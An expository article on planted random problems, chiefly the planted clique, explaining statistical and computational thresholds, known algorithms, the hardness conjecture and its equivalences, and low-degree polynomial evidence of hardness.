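# Planted problems and statistical-computational gaps

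## Hiding a known solution in random data

A planted problem is a random puzzle whose maker picks the answer first and then builds the data around it. The answer might be a circle of friends hidden in a social network, or a direction in which a cloud of data points spreads slightly more than in others. For many such puzzles, the data determine the answer and a computer with unlimited time could find it by trying every candidate, but nobody knows a fast algorithm for finding it. The range of difficulty where this happens is called a *statistical-computational gap*. Statisticians study these gaps to learn how much data a practical method needs. Cryptographers build on them because a code needs a secret that is easy to plant but hard to find. People who test AI systems can also use planted problems as difficult tasks that they can still grade, because they already know the answers.

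### A party with a planted group

Suppose that for each pair of guests at a party of $n$ people, a separate fair coin toss decides whether they are friends or strangers. The result is a random network, or graph, and mathematicians write this process as $G(n, 1/2)$. It is called the *null distribution* because nothing has been hidden in the graph.

Now suppose the host picks $k$ guests at random, tosses all the coins as before, and then makes all the chosen guests friends with one another, whatever their coins showed. A group in which everyone is friends with everyone else is a *clique*. This second process is the *planted distribution*, and the chosen group is the hidden solution. Jerrum and Kučera proposed the puzzle in the 1990s, according to *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* (2025).

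The host knows which guests are in the group. The solver isn't told this, but sees the finished list of friendships and knows $n$, $k$ and the exact recipe. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, points out that the group's location has to be random, because otherwise an algorithm with the answer written into it would succeed. So when researchers say that an algorithm works "with high probability", they mean that its probability of success, over the host's random choices and any the algorithm makes itself, tends to 1 as $n$ grows.

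Merrill and Tsilivis, in *Planted Clique as a Case Study for Statistical-Computational Gaps*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. Four guests form six pairs, so each possible network has probability $1/64$ under the null distribution. If the planted group is guests 1, 3 and 4, coin flips still decide whether guest 2 is friends with each of them. Half the time at least two of the three flips come up heads, which creates another trio of mutual friends that looks just like the planted one. A solver who picks at random among the visible trios names the right one about 72% of the time, and no method can do better, because the data do not contain the information needed to tell the trios apart.

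### Detection, recovery and refutation

*Detection* is the task of deciding whether a network came from the planted or the null distribution. A test can go wrong in two ways, and researchers add the two error probabilities together:

$$\Pr_{\text{planted}}[\text{test outputs "null"}] + \Pr_{\text{null}}[\text{test outputs "planted"}].$$

The error probabilities of a test that ignores the data sum to 1. *Strong detection* means that the sum goes to 0 as $n$ grows, and *weak detection* means that it stays below 1 by some fixed amount. At the four-guest party, a simple test guesses "planted" whenever a trio of mutual friends appears. It never misses a planted trio, but 23 of the 64 null networks contain a trio of mutual friends by chance, so its error probabilities sum to about 0.36.

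*Recovery* is the task of finding the hidden solution, given data from the planted distribution. If the solution is a group of $k$ guests, exact recovery means identifying all of them. Approximate recovery means identifying only part of the group, such as a fixed fraction.

*Refutation*, unlike the other tasks, concerns data with nothing hidden in them. A refutation algorithm receives a network and outputs either NO (meaning the network has no clique of size $k$) or MAYBE. It must never output NO on a network that has a clique of size $k$, however unlikely or contrived the network is. It must also output NO on almost every network from the null distribution, since otherwise an algorithm that always outputs MAYBE would qualify.

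The requirement that NO never be wrong is strict. One valid but weak refuter counts the friendships and outputs NO if there are fewer than the $k(k-1)/2$ that a clique of size $k$ contains. A null network has about $n^2/4$ friendships, so this refuter rules out only cliques that contain more than about 71% of the guests. The same count works much better as a detection test, which is allowed occasional mistakes.

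### Which task implies which

An algorithm for exact recovery can also be used for detection. We run it on a network of unknown origin and guess "planted" if the $k$ guests it outputs are all friends, and "null" otherwise. A refutation algorithm can be used for detection too, if we guess "null" when it outputs NO and "planted" when it outputs MAYBE. Wein notes that these arguments assume that the planted network contains the structure and that the null network almost never contains it by accident. The recovery argument also assumes that the output can be verified.

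At the party, anybody can verify that a proposed group of 40 guests is a clique by checking that all 780 pairs are friends. The clique could still have arisen by chance rather than been planted by the host, unless $k$ is large enough that chance cliques of that size do not occur. A planted solution to a logical formula is just as easy to check, one condition at a time.

Other models have no such test. In sparse principal component analysis, the solver receives $N$ random points in $n$ dimensions. The points have variance $1+\beta$ along a hidden direction $x$ and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to it, and only $k$ of the $n$ coordinates of $x$ are nonzero. The solver can score a proposed unit vector $v$ by the variance of the points along it. This score averages $1 + \beta (v \cdot x)^2$, where $v \cdot x$ measures how closely the two directions agree, and it fluctuates from sample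 to sample by a relative amount of about $\sqrt{2/N}$. A high score is evidence for $v$, but a direction slightly off the true one scores nearly as well, and there are so many sparse directions that some will score well by chance. Turning recovery into detection here requires a cutoff that the scores of null data rarely exceed in *any* sparse direction. Finding that cutoff takes a statistical argument, and the resulting test can give the wrong answer.

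Recovery is also less certain to give detection when it is only approximate, because a group that is mostly right may fail the check. There is no general reason for detection to give recovery, and sometimes it apparently doesn't. Bresler and Jiang (2023), in *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique*, study a party where the host raises the chance of friendship inside the group without forcing it to 1. The extra friendships raise the total count, so counting detects the group, but the total gives no information about who belongs to it. Suppose there are a million guests, a planted group of about 32,000 and a background chance of one half. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, their formulas imply that counting can detect an increase of about 0.001 in the chance of friendship, while the best known recovery algorithms need an increase of about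 0.03.

This gap may be partly an artefact of the chosen null distribution, since a null party with slightly more friendships overall would defeat the counting test. Bresler and Jiang make this adjustment to get a detection problem hard enough to support conclusions about recovery. But Wein notes that it sometimes seems difficult to close the gap completely while keeping the null distribution simple.

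Recovery and refutation do not imply each other in general, because recovery is a task about planted data and a refuter's success rate depends on null data. For example, suppose a network in which every node has exactly $d$ neighbours contains a hidden colouring with $c$ colours, so that no two neighbours share a colour. According to Wein, for a large fixed $c$, detection and better-than-chance approximate recovery become easy once $d$ exceeds $c^2$, but refutation becomes easy only once $d$ exceeds $4c^2$.

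These distinctions mostly don't matter for the planted clique problem. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, proved that most versions of the hardness conjecture are equivalent, whether they concern finding the clique or detecting it. The clique is therefore a convenient first example but a slightly misleading one, because the distinctions can matter for other planted problems.

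### Two thresholds and three regimes

Every planted model has a parameter that sets the strength of the signal. In the party example, it is the group size $k$; in other models, it may be the number of samples or the excess variance $\beta$. Two values of this parameter matter.

The *statistical threshold* is the strength above which unlimited computation can detect or recover the solution. Below it the problem is *impossible* because, as with the four guests, the data do not single out the answer. The *computational threshold* is the strength above which a known polynomial-time algorithm succeeds, meaning one whose running time stays below a fixed power of the input size. Above it the problem is called *easy*, though the algorithm may be sophisticated and slow in practice. The *hard* regime between the two thresholds is the statistical-computational gap. For a party of a million guests, the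 statistical threshold is a hidden group of about 40, and the computational threshold is on the order of 1,000. A hidden group of 200 is therefore almost certainly the only clique of its size in the network, but nobody knows a fast way to find it.

Thresholds can differ between tasks, as with the dense group, so calling a model "hard" at some signal strength means little without naming the task.

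Problems described as "hard" also vary widely in running time. Exhaustive search for a planted clique takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of $n$ but much more slowly than an exponential. For some versions of community detection, the task of sorting a network's members into hidden communities, researchers conjecture that the running time jumps to nearly exponential as soon as the signal drops below the computational threshold.

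Of the three regimes, the hard one is the least firmly established. Researchers show that a problem is easy by giving an algorithm and proving that it works, and they use classical statistics to show that a problem is impossible. But the computational threshold refers to *known* algorithms, so a new algorithm could lower it and shrink the gap. According to *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026), whether the hardness is intrinsic is still the central question of the field.

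### Why P ≠ NP would not settle the matter

The standard theory of hard problems in computer science concerns two classes, P and NP. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, and NP contains those for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding a clique of 300 Facebook users, meaning 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300. If P differs from NP, as Fortnow and most of the field believe, then no polynomial-time algorithm finds the largest clique in every network.

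P ≠ NP is a statement about *worst-case* hardness. It implies that every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs, but these may be rare and contrived. A planted problem needs *average-case* hardness, meaning that fast algorithms fail on typical inputs from one particular distribution. Worst-case hardness does not imply average-case hardness. For example, finding the largest clique in a graph is NP-hard, but a planted clique is easy to find when its size $k$ is large.

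Polynomial *expected* running time is a poor definition of "easy on average" because whether an algorithm meets it can depend on the kind of machine. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) gives the example of an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps on every input of $n$ bits except one, where it takes $2^n$. There are $2^n$ inputs, so the bad one adds only about 1 step to the average. On a machine that squares every running time, the bad input takes $2^{2n}$ steps and adds $2^n$ to the average, so the algorithm's expected running time becomes exponential. Leonid Levin's definition avoids this by requiring that the probability of the algorithm running for more than $T$ steps be at most a polynomial in $n$ divided by $T^c$, for some constant $c > 0$. Work on planted problems usually uses a simpler requirement, that the algorithm always run in polynomial time and be right with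 high probability.

The natural way to prove that P ≠ NP implies that some problem in NP is hard on average would be to take an algorithm that works on most random inputs and use its outputs on several of them to solve an arbitrary worst-case input. Bogdanov and Trevisan review results showing that, under standard assumptions, no such procedure can work if it must choose all its queries before seeing any output. These results don't rule out procedures that choose queries based on earlier outputs or that inspect the algorithm's code.

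The question was still open in October 2026, when Goldberg, Hu and colleagues studied it for the polynomial hierarchy, a larger family of problems that extends NP, in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*. The best general result for the hierarchy is Shuichi Hirahara's proof that if every problem in it is easy on average, then each has a worst-case algorithm that runs in time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, which is only slightly better than exponential. So nobody has ruled out Heuristica, Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world in which NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average.

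Even excluding Heuristica would show only that some distribution over some problem in NP is hard, possibly a very artificial one. It would leave open whether the party problem is hard.

The implication does run the other way. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm would find the planted group, because checking a group is fast. A proof that the planted clique is hard would therefore also prove P ≠ NP, which Fortnow does not expect to see in a lifetime. (Worst-case conjectures can fail too: the exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, fell in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes.)

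Hardness inside the gap is thus still a conjecture for all of these models. For the clique, Bresler and Jiang state it this way: if $k$ stays below $n^{b}$ for some fixed $b < 1/2$, then the two error probabilities of any polynomial-time test sum to at least 1 in the limit, so no fast test beats one that ignores the data. The evidence is decades of failed attempts to do better and proofs that particular families of algorithms fail. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) bases public-key encryption partly on a stronger version, which also rules out algorithms somewhat slower than polynomial time.

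## The planted clique problem

In graph terms, the guests at the party are *vertices*, the friendships are *edges*, and two vertices are *adjacent* if an edge joins them. Researchers write the null distribution as $G(n,1/2)$ and the planted distribution as $G(n,1/2,k)$. A counting argument gives the statistical threshold, and a series of algorithms gives the computational one.

### The smallest clique that stands out

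A set of $k$ vertices contains $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so it forms a clique in the null graph with probability $2^{-k(k-1)/2}$. Multiplying by the number of such sets gives the expected number of $k$-cliques that arise by chance:

$$\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2} \;\le\; \frac{1}{k!}\left(n\cdot 2^{-(k-1)/2}\right)^k.$$

Once $k$ exceeds $2\log_2 n + 1$, the quantity in the large brackets drops below 1 and the expected number falls rapidly towards zero. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) gives the standard form of the result, which is that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the largest clique in a null graph almost certainly has between $(2-\varepsilon)\log_2 n$ and $(2+\varepsilon)\log_2 n$ vertices.

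For a million vertices, $2\log_2 n$ is 39.9. The expected number of chance cliques of size 40 is about $2\times10^{-43}$, so a planted clique of that size is almost certainly the only one, apart from any formed by replacing some of its members. Replacing one member requires an outside vertex adjacent to the other 39, and the expected number of such swaps is about 0.00007.

The figure of 40 is slightly too high because the $k!$ in the formula still matters at this size. A null graph on a million vertices contains about 130 cliques of size 33 on average, but only about 0.0005 of size 34. Researchers quote $2\log_2 n$ because the correction becomes negligible relative to $\log n$ as $n$ grows. Well below the threshold, the same graph contains about 40 quadrillion cliques of size 30 by chance, so planting one more makes no visible difference.

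Exhaustive search works down to this threshold. It tries every set of slightly more than $2\log_2 n$ vertices until it finds a clique, then adds every vertex adjacent to all of the clique's vertices. There are roughly $n^{2\log_2 n}$ sets to try, or about $10^{192}$ of size 40 in the example. A better search grows cliques one vertex at a time and abandons a set as soon as two of its vertices are not adjacent, but a null graph of this size still contains about $10^{47}$ cliques of all sizes.

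Faster general algorithms help only a little. According to *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), the fastest known algorithm for finding a $k$-clique in an arbitrary graph takes time $n^{\omega k/3}$, where $n^{\omega}$ is the time needed to multiply two $n\times n$ matrices. An OpenAI model lowered $\omega$ to 2.25 in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports. The exponent is then $0.75k$ rather than $k$, but it still grows with $\log n$ when $k$ does.

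### From degrees to eigenvectors

The fast algorithms all need cliques of roughly order $\sqrt n$, which is 1,000 when $n$ is a million. Kučera's 1995 method uses only *degrees*, the number of edges at each vertex. Degrees in the null graph vary around $n/2$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt n/2$, here 500. Being in the clique raises a vertex's degree by about $k/2$ on average. With $k = 1{,}000$, the rise is one standard deviation, which is far too little to identify the clique because about 160,000 vertices outside it exceed the average by at least that much by chance.

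Choosing the $k$ vertices of highest degree recovers the clique exactly only if every clique member has a higher degree than every vertex outside the clique. In a million-vertex graph, the clique must raise its members' degrees by almost nine standard deviations, which requires a clique of nearly 9,000 vertices. In general, the method needs $k \ge C\sqrt{n\log n}$ for some constant $C$. It runs in time proportional to $n^2$, about the time needed to read the graph.

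Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov removed the logarithmic factor in 1998. Their algorithm uses the adjacency matrix, an $n\times n$ table with a 1 for each adjacent pair and a 0 otherwise. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of $n$ numbers that is only rescaled when multiplied by the matrix, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The top eigenvector is nearly constant, with an eigenvalue near $n/2$, and reflects only that half the pairs are edges. Random variation in the edges produces eigenvalues up to about $\sqrt n$. The clique adds an eigenvalue of about $k/2$, whose eigenvector is concentrated on the clique's members.

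If $k$ is a large enough multiple of $\sqrt n$, the clique's eigenvalue is the second largest. The algorithm computes the second eigenvector, takes the $k$ vertices with the largest entries in absolute value, and outputs every vertex adjacent to at least three quarters of them. This last step corrects the errors in the initial list. The proof covers $k \ge 10\sqrt n$, and the running time is of order $n^3$. For a million vertices, the guarantee requires a clique of at least 10,000 vertices, which is no better than counting degrees. The algorithm has an advantage only for larger $n$. For detection alone, Kunisky and Mao note that the largest eigenvalue of a suitably centred matrix is enough once $k \ge \sqrt n$.

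### Guessing a few members first

The 1998 paper also contains a trick that makes the constant in front of $\sqrt n$ almost irrelevant. If $k = \lambda\sqrt n$, a clique of 500 in the million-vertex graph has $\lambda = 0.5$. Keeping only the vertices adjacent to two chosen members of the clique leaves the rest of the clique and about a quarter of the vertices outside it, roughly 250,000. The square root of 250,000 is 500, so $\lambda$ is about 1 in the smaller graph. Each further member used as a *seed* multiplies $\lambda$ by another $\sqrt2$.

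The algorithm doesn't know any members of the clique, so it has to try many seed sets and run the basic method on each. A random pair lies inside the clique with probability one in four million, so several million random pairs are enough. Using $s$ seeds multiplies the running time by about $n^{s/2}$. The original version tried every seed set and was much slower, with a stated running time that works out to $n^{13}$ for $\lambda = 1$.

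So for any fixed $\lambda$, however small, some polynomial-time algorithm finds the clique. The method no longer runs in polynomial time when $k$ is smaller than $\sqrt n$ by a fixed power of $n$. If $k = n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, bringing $\lambda$ back up to 1 takes $2\varepsilon\log_2 n$ seeds, and the number of seed sets to try grows as $n^{\Theta(\log n)}$, which makes the method a form of exhaustive search.

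### Message passing and signed counts

Deshpande and Montanari (2015) gave an algorithm that finds planted cliques as small as $k = \sqrt{n/e} \approx 0.61\sqrt n$, or 607 vertices in a million, in time of order $n^2\log n$. Counting degrees is like a vote in which every vertex has equal weight. Their algorithm, a form of *belief propagation*, repeats the vote and gives more weight to vertices that earlier rounds marked as likely members. Each vertex passes its current estimate to the others, leaving out whatever the recipient contributed, so that no estimate feeds straight back into itself. They asked whether $\sqrt{n/e}$ had a fundamental computational meaning or was specific to their algorithm.

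Kunisky and Mao's algorithms of September 2026 largely answer this, and they also show where the number $e$ comes from. The algorithms assign $+1$ to each adjacent pair of vertices and $-1$ to each non-adjacent pair. They then place a small connected pattern with $v$ vertices on the graph in every possible way, multiply the values along its edges for each placement, and add up the products. In a null graph each product is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, so the total averages zero. In a planted graph every placement inside the clique contributes $+1$, and there are about $k^v$ of these.

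For a single pattern and $\lambda < 1$ the random fluctuations swamp this signal. But the totals for different patterns are uncorrelated in the null graph, so it helps to add up a whole family $\mathcal H$ of them (counted with labelled vertices). The squared signal divided by the null variance is then about

$$\frac{(|\mathcal H|\,k^v)^2}{|\mathcal H|\,v!\,n^v} \;=\; \frac{|\mathcal H|}{v!}\,\lambda^{2v}.$$

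If the family has about $c^v v!$ members, this equals $(c\lambda^2)^v$, which grows without bound as the patterns get larger if $\lambda > 1/\sqrt c$. There are $v^{v-2}$ labelled trees on $v$ vertices, so $c = e$ and the threshold is $1/\sqrt e$, exactly the message-passing threshold. Specialists already understood Deshpande and Montanari's algorithm as counting signed trees.

Richer families of patterns work for smaller cliques, but the total is hard to compute. Kunisky and Mao restrict the patterns by *treewidth*, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree (trees have treewidth 1). They colour the vertices at random and count only placements whose vertices all have different colours, which lets them build the count piece by piece. Patterns of treewidth at most $t$ then take time about $n^{t+1}$. For $t = 2$, the constant $c$ is about 9.07, so the method works down to $\lambda =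 0.332$. Fast matrix multiplication cuts the time for this case from $n^3$ to $n^\omega$.

For still smaller cliques, they go back to trees and combine them with seed sets. They put all the seed sets along one side of a rectangular matrix and process them together rather than one after another. The table gives the exponent of $n$ in the running time of randomised algorithms before and after their paper.

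| Clique size as a multiple of $\sqrt n$ | Size when $n$ = 1,000,000 | Exponent from earlier work | Exponent from Kunisky and Mao |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6066 | 607 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.4289 | 429 | 2.50 | 2.04 |
| 0.3320 | 332 | 3.00 | 2.37 |
| 0.3033 | 303 | 3.00 | 2.37 |
| 0.2145 | 215 | 3.50 | 2.79 |
| 0.1517 | 152 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| 0.1073 | 107 | 4.50 | 3.72 |
| 0.0759 | 76 | 5.00 | 4.20 |

The two entries of 2.37 use the best upper bound on $\omega$ known before October 2026. They now drop to 2.25, and one more seed brings the entry below them to 2.75. If $\omega$ turns out to be 2, as many researchers expect, then finding cliques of about $0.30\sqrt n$ takes hardly longer than reading the graph, and $\sqrt{n/e}$ has no special meaning. Deterministic algorithms that must work for any location of the clique are currently slower, by a factor of up to $n$.

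The table also complicates the example of a hidden group of 200 at a party of a million. The group has size $0.2\sqrt n$, so a polynomial-time algorithm can find it, but with an exponent of 3.25 the algorithm needs about $3\times10^{19}$ steps, which is impractical. "Hard" and "easy" describe how running time grows with $n$, so neither term applies to a single graph of fixed size.

### A random walk that misses even large cliques

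The *Metropolis process*, another natural method, does much worse than all of these. It is a random walk on cliques that picks a vertex at random at each step. A vertex adjacent to the whole current clique joins it, and a vertex already in the clique leaves with a fixed probability, so the walk is biased toward larger cliques but can leave a clique that cannot grow. Jerrum proved in 1992 that, from some starting points, this walk takes more than polynomial time to find a planted clique of size $n^\beta$ when $\beta < 1/2$.

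A rough count shows the difficulty. Suppose the current clique has $i$ planted members and $j$ others. About $k/2^j$ planted vertices and $n/2^{i+j}$ ordinary ones could still join, so planted vertices are the majority of candidates only when $2^i > n/k$. With a planted clique of 10,000 among a million vertices, the walk needs seven planted members to reach that point. At the start only one addition in a hundred is planted, and the walk typically runs out of candidates at around 20 vertices.

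That count does not require $\beta < 1/2$. Chen, Mossel and Zadik proved in 2023 that the walk fails for every $\beta < 1$, and in a wide range of settings it fails even from the empty clique. Sorting the vertices by degree finds the clique for much of the range $\beta < 1$. Jerrum's theorem was the first formal evidence that small planted cliques are hard to find, but that evidence now looks weak because the same walk also fails where the problem is easy. Kunisky and Mao cite later work in which a modified walk finds cliques of order $\sqrt n$.

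### The conjecture

Bresler and Jiang state the *planted clique conjecture* for detection. Hirahara and Shimizu take a recovery version as standard, under which, for every constant $\alpha$ between 0 and $1/2$, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm finds the clique with probability $1/2$ when $k = n^{1/2-\alpha}$. This version does not cover every size below $\sqrt n$. For example, it does not apply to a clique of size $\sqrt n/\log n$, which is larger than $n^{1/2-\alpha}$ for every fixed $\alpha$ once $n is large enough, although nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that size either.

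The strongest version of the planted clique conjecture that *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* mentions is due to Manurangsi, Rubinstein and Schramm. It rules out algorithms that run in time $n^{o(\log n)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $\log n$. Exhaustive search takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$, so the conjecture could hardly be made stronger.

As of November 2026, according to the same paper, no known polynomial-time algorithm detects cliques of size $o(\sqrt n)$. This is some evidence of hardness, since AI systems overturned several other beliefs about hardness in the past year. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Lance Fortnow's index of the computer science in OpenAI's October release, lists a proof of the unique games conjecture and the faster matrix multiplication, but none of its titles concerns planted cliques. The planted clique conjecture never depended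 on the exponential-time hypothesis, which has been refuted. That hypothesis did imply that finding a $k$-clique in an arbitrary graph takes time $n^{\Omega(k)}$, so its refutation removes one reason to believe this bound, though Computational Complexity points out that the bound could still hold.

Eigenvectors, convex programs, message passing, gradient descent and a combinatorial pruning method all find the planted clique only down to a size of some constant multiple of $\sqrt n$, despite their different designs. The algorithms that provably fail on smaller cliques include low-degree polynomials and, up to a small margin, sum-of-squares programs.

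### Why the versions are equivalent

Jerrum and Kučera posed the problem of finding the planted clique, but most later work relies on a version suggested by Michael Saks, in which the task is only to decide whether there is one. In 2007, Alon, Andoni and colleagues showed how to use an algorithm for detecting a planted clique to find it. For each vertex, their method deletes that vertex and all its neighbors from the graph, then runs the detection algorithm on what is left. This removes the whole clique if the vertex belongs to it, leaving a purely random graph, but only about half the clique otherwise.

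The argument runs the detector once per vertex, so it needs a detector that is almost never wrong. With a million vertices, an error rate of 1% would misclassify 10,000 of them. Hirahara and Shimizu showed how to get such a detector by turning modest success into near-certain success. One of their tools relies on random subsets of the vertices, each of which gives a smaller planted problem with its share of the clique. A single graph therefore provides a huge number of smaller ones. An algorithm that rarely works will work on some of them, and the piece of clique it returns is easy to check and extend to the rest.

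Consequently, if some polynomial-time algorithm found planted cliques of some size $n^{1/2-\alpha}$ in only a $1/n^{100}$ fraction of graphs, then another algorithm would find cliques somewhat below $\sqrt n$ with a failure probability exponentially small in a power of $n$. Hirahara and Shimizu also prove that the conjecture is equivalent to a worst-case statement about finding large cliques in graphs that are nearly *incompressible*, meaning that no computer program much shorter than the graph's description can print the graph. Without the restriction to such graphs, the corresponding problem is NP-hard, so the restriction is essentially all that separates the planted clique conjecture from a standard worst-case assumption.

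Refutation is not known to belong to this group. An efficient refuter for cliques of size $n^{1/2-\alpha}$ would disprove the conjecture, but nobody has shown that disproving the conjecture would yield a refuter. Hirahara and Shimizu place refutation in a second family of equivalent statements, which also includes deciding whether a null graph has a clique of that size in polynomial time on average.

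Detection also differs from recovery in how often a fast algorithm can succeed. Planting a clique adds about $k^2/4$ edges, while the number of edges in a null graph has a standard deviation of about $n/(2\sqrt2)$. With a million vertices and a clique of 100, the clique adds about 2,475 edges and the standard deviation is about 354,000. A test that guesses "planted" whenever the count is above average is barely better than a coin toss, since its two error probabilities sum to about 0.997. The test's *advantage* is 1 minus this sum, and for edge counting it is of order $k^2/n$.

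Elrazik, Robere and colleagues (2022) based results about NP-complete problems on the assumption that no efficient test has an advantage above $1/n$. This assumption was false, because edge counting has a larger advantage. Hirahara and Shimizu pointed this out and showed how to repair the results with a weaker bound that follows from the ordinary conjecture.

They also proved that, if the conjecture holds, no polynomial-time test beats edge counting by any fixed power of $n$. This result applies when each vertex joins the clique independently with probability $k/n$, so that the clique's size varies slightly. When the size is fixed, they could not prove a similarly small bound for $k$ between $n^{1/3}$ and $n^{1/2}$. *On optimal distinguishers for Planted Clique* sharpens the result for varying size by showing that the best possible advantage is $k^2/(2\sqrt\pi\,n)$, up to a factor that tends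 to 1, and that edge counting achieves it.

The same paper shows how to plant a clique that is harder to detect. Ordinary planting adds edges and never removes any, so counting edges helps reveal the clique. The paper instead reweights the planted graphs slightly, so that the edge count and other simple statistics are almost the same as in a null graph, and then adds a little noise. The resulting graphs still contain a clique of size $n^{1/2-\alpha}$ and can be generated in polynomial time. If the conjecture holds, every polynomial-time test has an advantage below $n^{-D}$ on them, for any constant $D$ fixed in advance.

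## Low-degree polynomials as a test of hardness

Polynomials of low degree in the data provably miss small planted cliques, as do other families of algorithms. Researchers use this family most often as evidence of hardness because it includes most of the fast methods they know.

### Counts as polynomials

Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if vertices $i$ and $j$ are adjacent and 0 otherwise. The number of edges is the sum of all the $x_{ij}$, a polynomial of degree 1. The number of triangles is the sum of the products $x_{ij}x_{jl}x_{il}$, a polynomial of degree 3, because each product is 1 only when all three pairs are edges. The American Institute of Mathematics workshop report *Low-degree polynomial methods in average-case complexity* uses these two counts as its first examples.

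A low-degree test evaluates a polynomial and compares the result with a cutoff. It works if the polynomial's average on planted graphs is many standard deviations away from its average on null graphs, using the larger of the two standard deviations as the unit. If the averages are 10 standard deviations apart, then by Chebyshev's inequality a cutoff halfway between them gives the wrong answer at most 4% of the time under either distribution. A polynomial *strongly separates* the distributions if this distance grows without bound as $n$ grows.

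### The low-degree advantage

Finding the best polynomial of a given degree has an exact solution if we measure the spread only under the null distribution. The *low-degree advantage* at degree $D$ is

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{D} \;=\; \max_{\deg f \le D}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{planted}}[f]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{null}}[f^2]}}.$$

The constant polynomial $f = 1$ scores 1, so the advantage is at least 1. For the best polynomial, the squared distance between its averages under the two distributions, measured in null standard deviations, is $\mathrm{Adv}_D^2 - 1$. If this distance stays bounded as $n$ grows, no polynomial of degree $D$ strongly separates the distributions.

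A large advantage does not guarantee a working test, because a few rare planted instances can inflate the planted average. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (Choi, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to exclude such instances from the planted distribution before calculating the advantage.

To compute the advantage, we code edges as $+1$ and non-edges as $-1$, as in Kunisky and Mao's signed counts, and write $\chi_S$ for the product of the signs in a set $S$ of vertex pairs. In a null graph, $\chi_S$ averages zero unless $S$ is empty, and its square is always 1. Two different products are uncorrelated because at least one sign appears in only one of them. If we treat the null average of $f \cdot g$ as the inner product of $f$ and $g$, the products $\chi_S$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Every function of the graph is a linear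 combination of them, and the polynomials of degree at most $D$ are the combinations that use only sets of at most $D$ pairs.

The *likelihood ratio* $L$ of a graph is its probability under the planted distribution divided by its probability under the null. With unlimited computation, comparing $L$ with 1 gives the test with the smallest possible sum of errors. For any $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{planted}}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{null}}[L \cdot f],$$

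so the numerator of the advantage is the inner product of $L$ and $f$. A polynomial of degree $D$ has no component along the axes with more than $D$ pairs, so we can drop those components from $L$ as well. Call what remains $L^{\le D}$. Its inner product with a vector of length 1 is largest when that vector points in the same direction, and the maximum is then the length of $L^{\le D}$. The component of $L$ along $\chi_S$ is the planted average of $\chi_S$, so Pythagoras gives

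$$\mathrm{Adv}_D^2 \;=\; \|L^{\le D}\|^2 \;=\; \sum_{|S|\le D} \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{planted}}[\chi_S]\big)^2 .$$

The four-guest party with a planted trio is small enough to check by hand. The empty set contributes 1 to the squared advantage. Each of the six single pairs has a planted average of $1/2$, the probability that both guests belong to the trio, and contributes $1/4$. Each of the twelve two-edge paths and four triangles contributes $1/16$, and patterns that touch all four guests contribute nothing. The squared advantage is therefore 2.5 at degree 1, 3.25 at degree 2 and 3.5 at degree 3. The likelihood ratio equals the number of trios in the network divided by its null average of $1/2$, so it is a polynomial of degree 3 and higher degrees add nothing. For a planted clique of 200 vertices, the likelihood ratio has degree 19,900.

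### The calculation for planted clique

*A Tutorial on the Method of Orthogonal Polynomials for Random Graphs* (Mao, 2025) gives the full calculation. For a given clique, $\chi_S$ equals 1 if every pair in $S$ lies inside the clique and averages zero otherwise. Its average under the planted distribution is therefore the probability that the clique contains all $|V(S)|$ vertices that $S$ touches. This probability is about $(k/n)^{|V(S)|}$, so $S$ contributes about $(k/n)^{2|V(S)|}$ to the squared advantage.

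The roughly $n^2/2$ single edges together contribute $k^4/(2n^2)$, and the roughly $n^3/6$ triangles contribute $k^6/(6n^3)$. The table gives these totals for a million vertices.

| Pattern | Total contribution | $k$ = 200 | $k$ = 1,000 | $k$ = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single edge | $k^4/(2n^2)$ | 0.0008 | 0.5 | 310 |
| Two-edge path | $k^6/(2n^3)$ | 0.00003 | 0.5 | 7,800 |
| Triangle | $k^6/(6n^3)$ | 0.00001 | 0.17 | 2,600 |
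| Clique of four | $k^8/(24n^4)$ | 0.0000001 | 0.04 | 16,000 |

All the entries are powers of $k^2/n$ times a constant, so they go from small to large as $k$ passes $\sqrt n$. Below that size each pattern contributes little, but the number of patterns also matters, and there can be up to $2^{v(v-1)/2}$ of them on $v$ vertices.

Suppose $k = n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$. The patterns on $v$ vertices together contribute at most about $n^{-2\varepsilon v}\,2^{v^2/2}$. The first factor outweighs the second until $v$ reaches about $4\varepsilon\log_2 n$. Typical patterns on that many vertices have about $(\log n)^2$ edges, up to a constant factor, so a degree limit $D$ well below $(\log n)^2$ excludes them. The limit allows patterns with more vertices only if they are sparse. At most $v^{2D}$ patterns on $v$ given vertices have $D$ edges or fewer, which is too few to offset the factor $n^{-2\varepsilon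 v}$. Mao proves that everything except the constant term tends to zero if $D$ grows more slowly than $(\log n/\log\log n)^2$.

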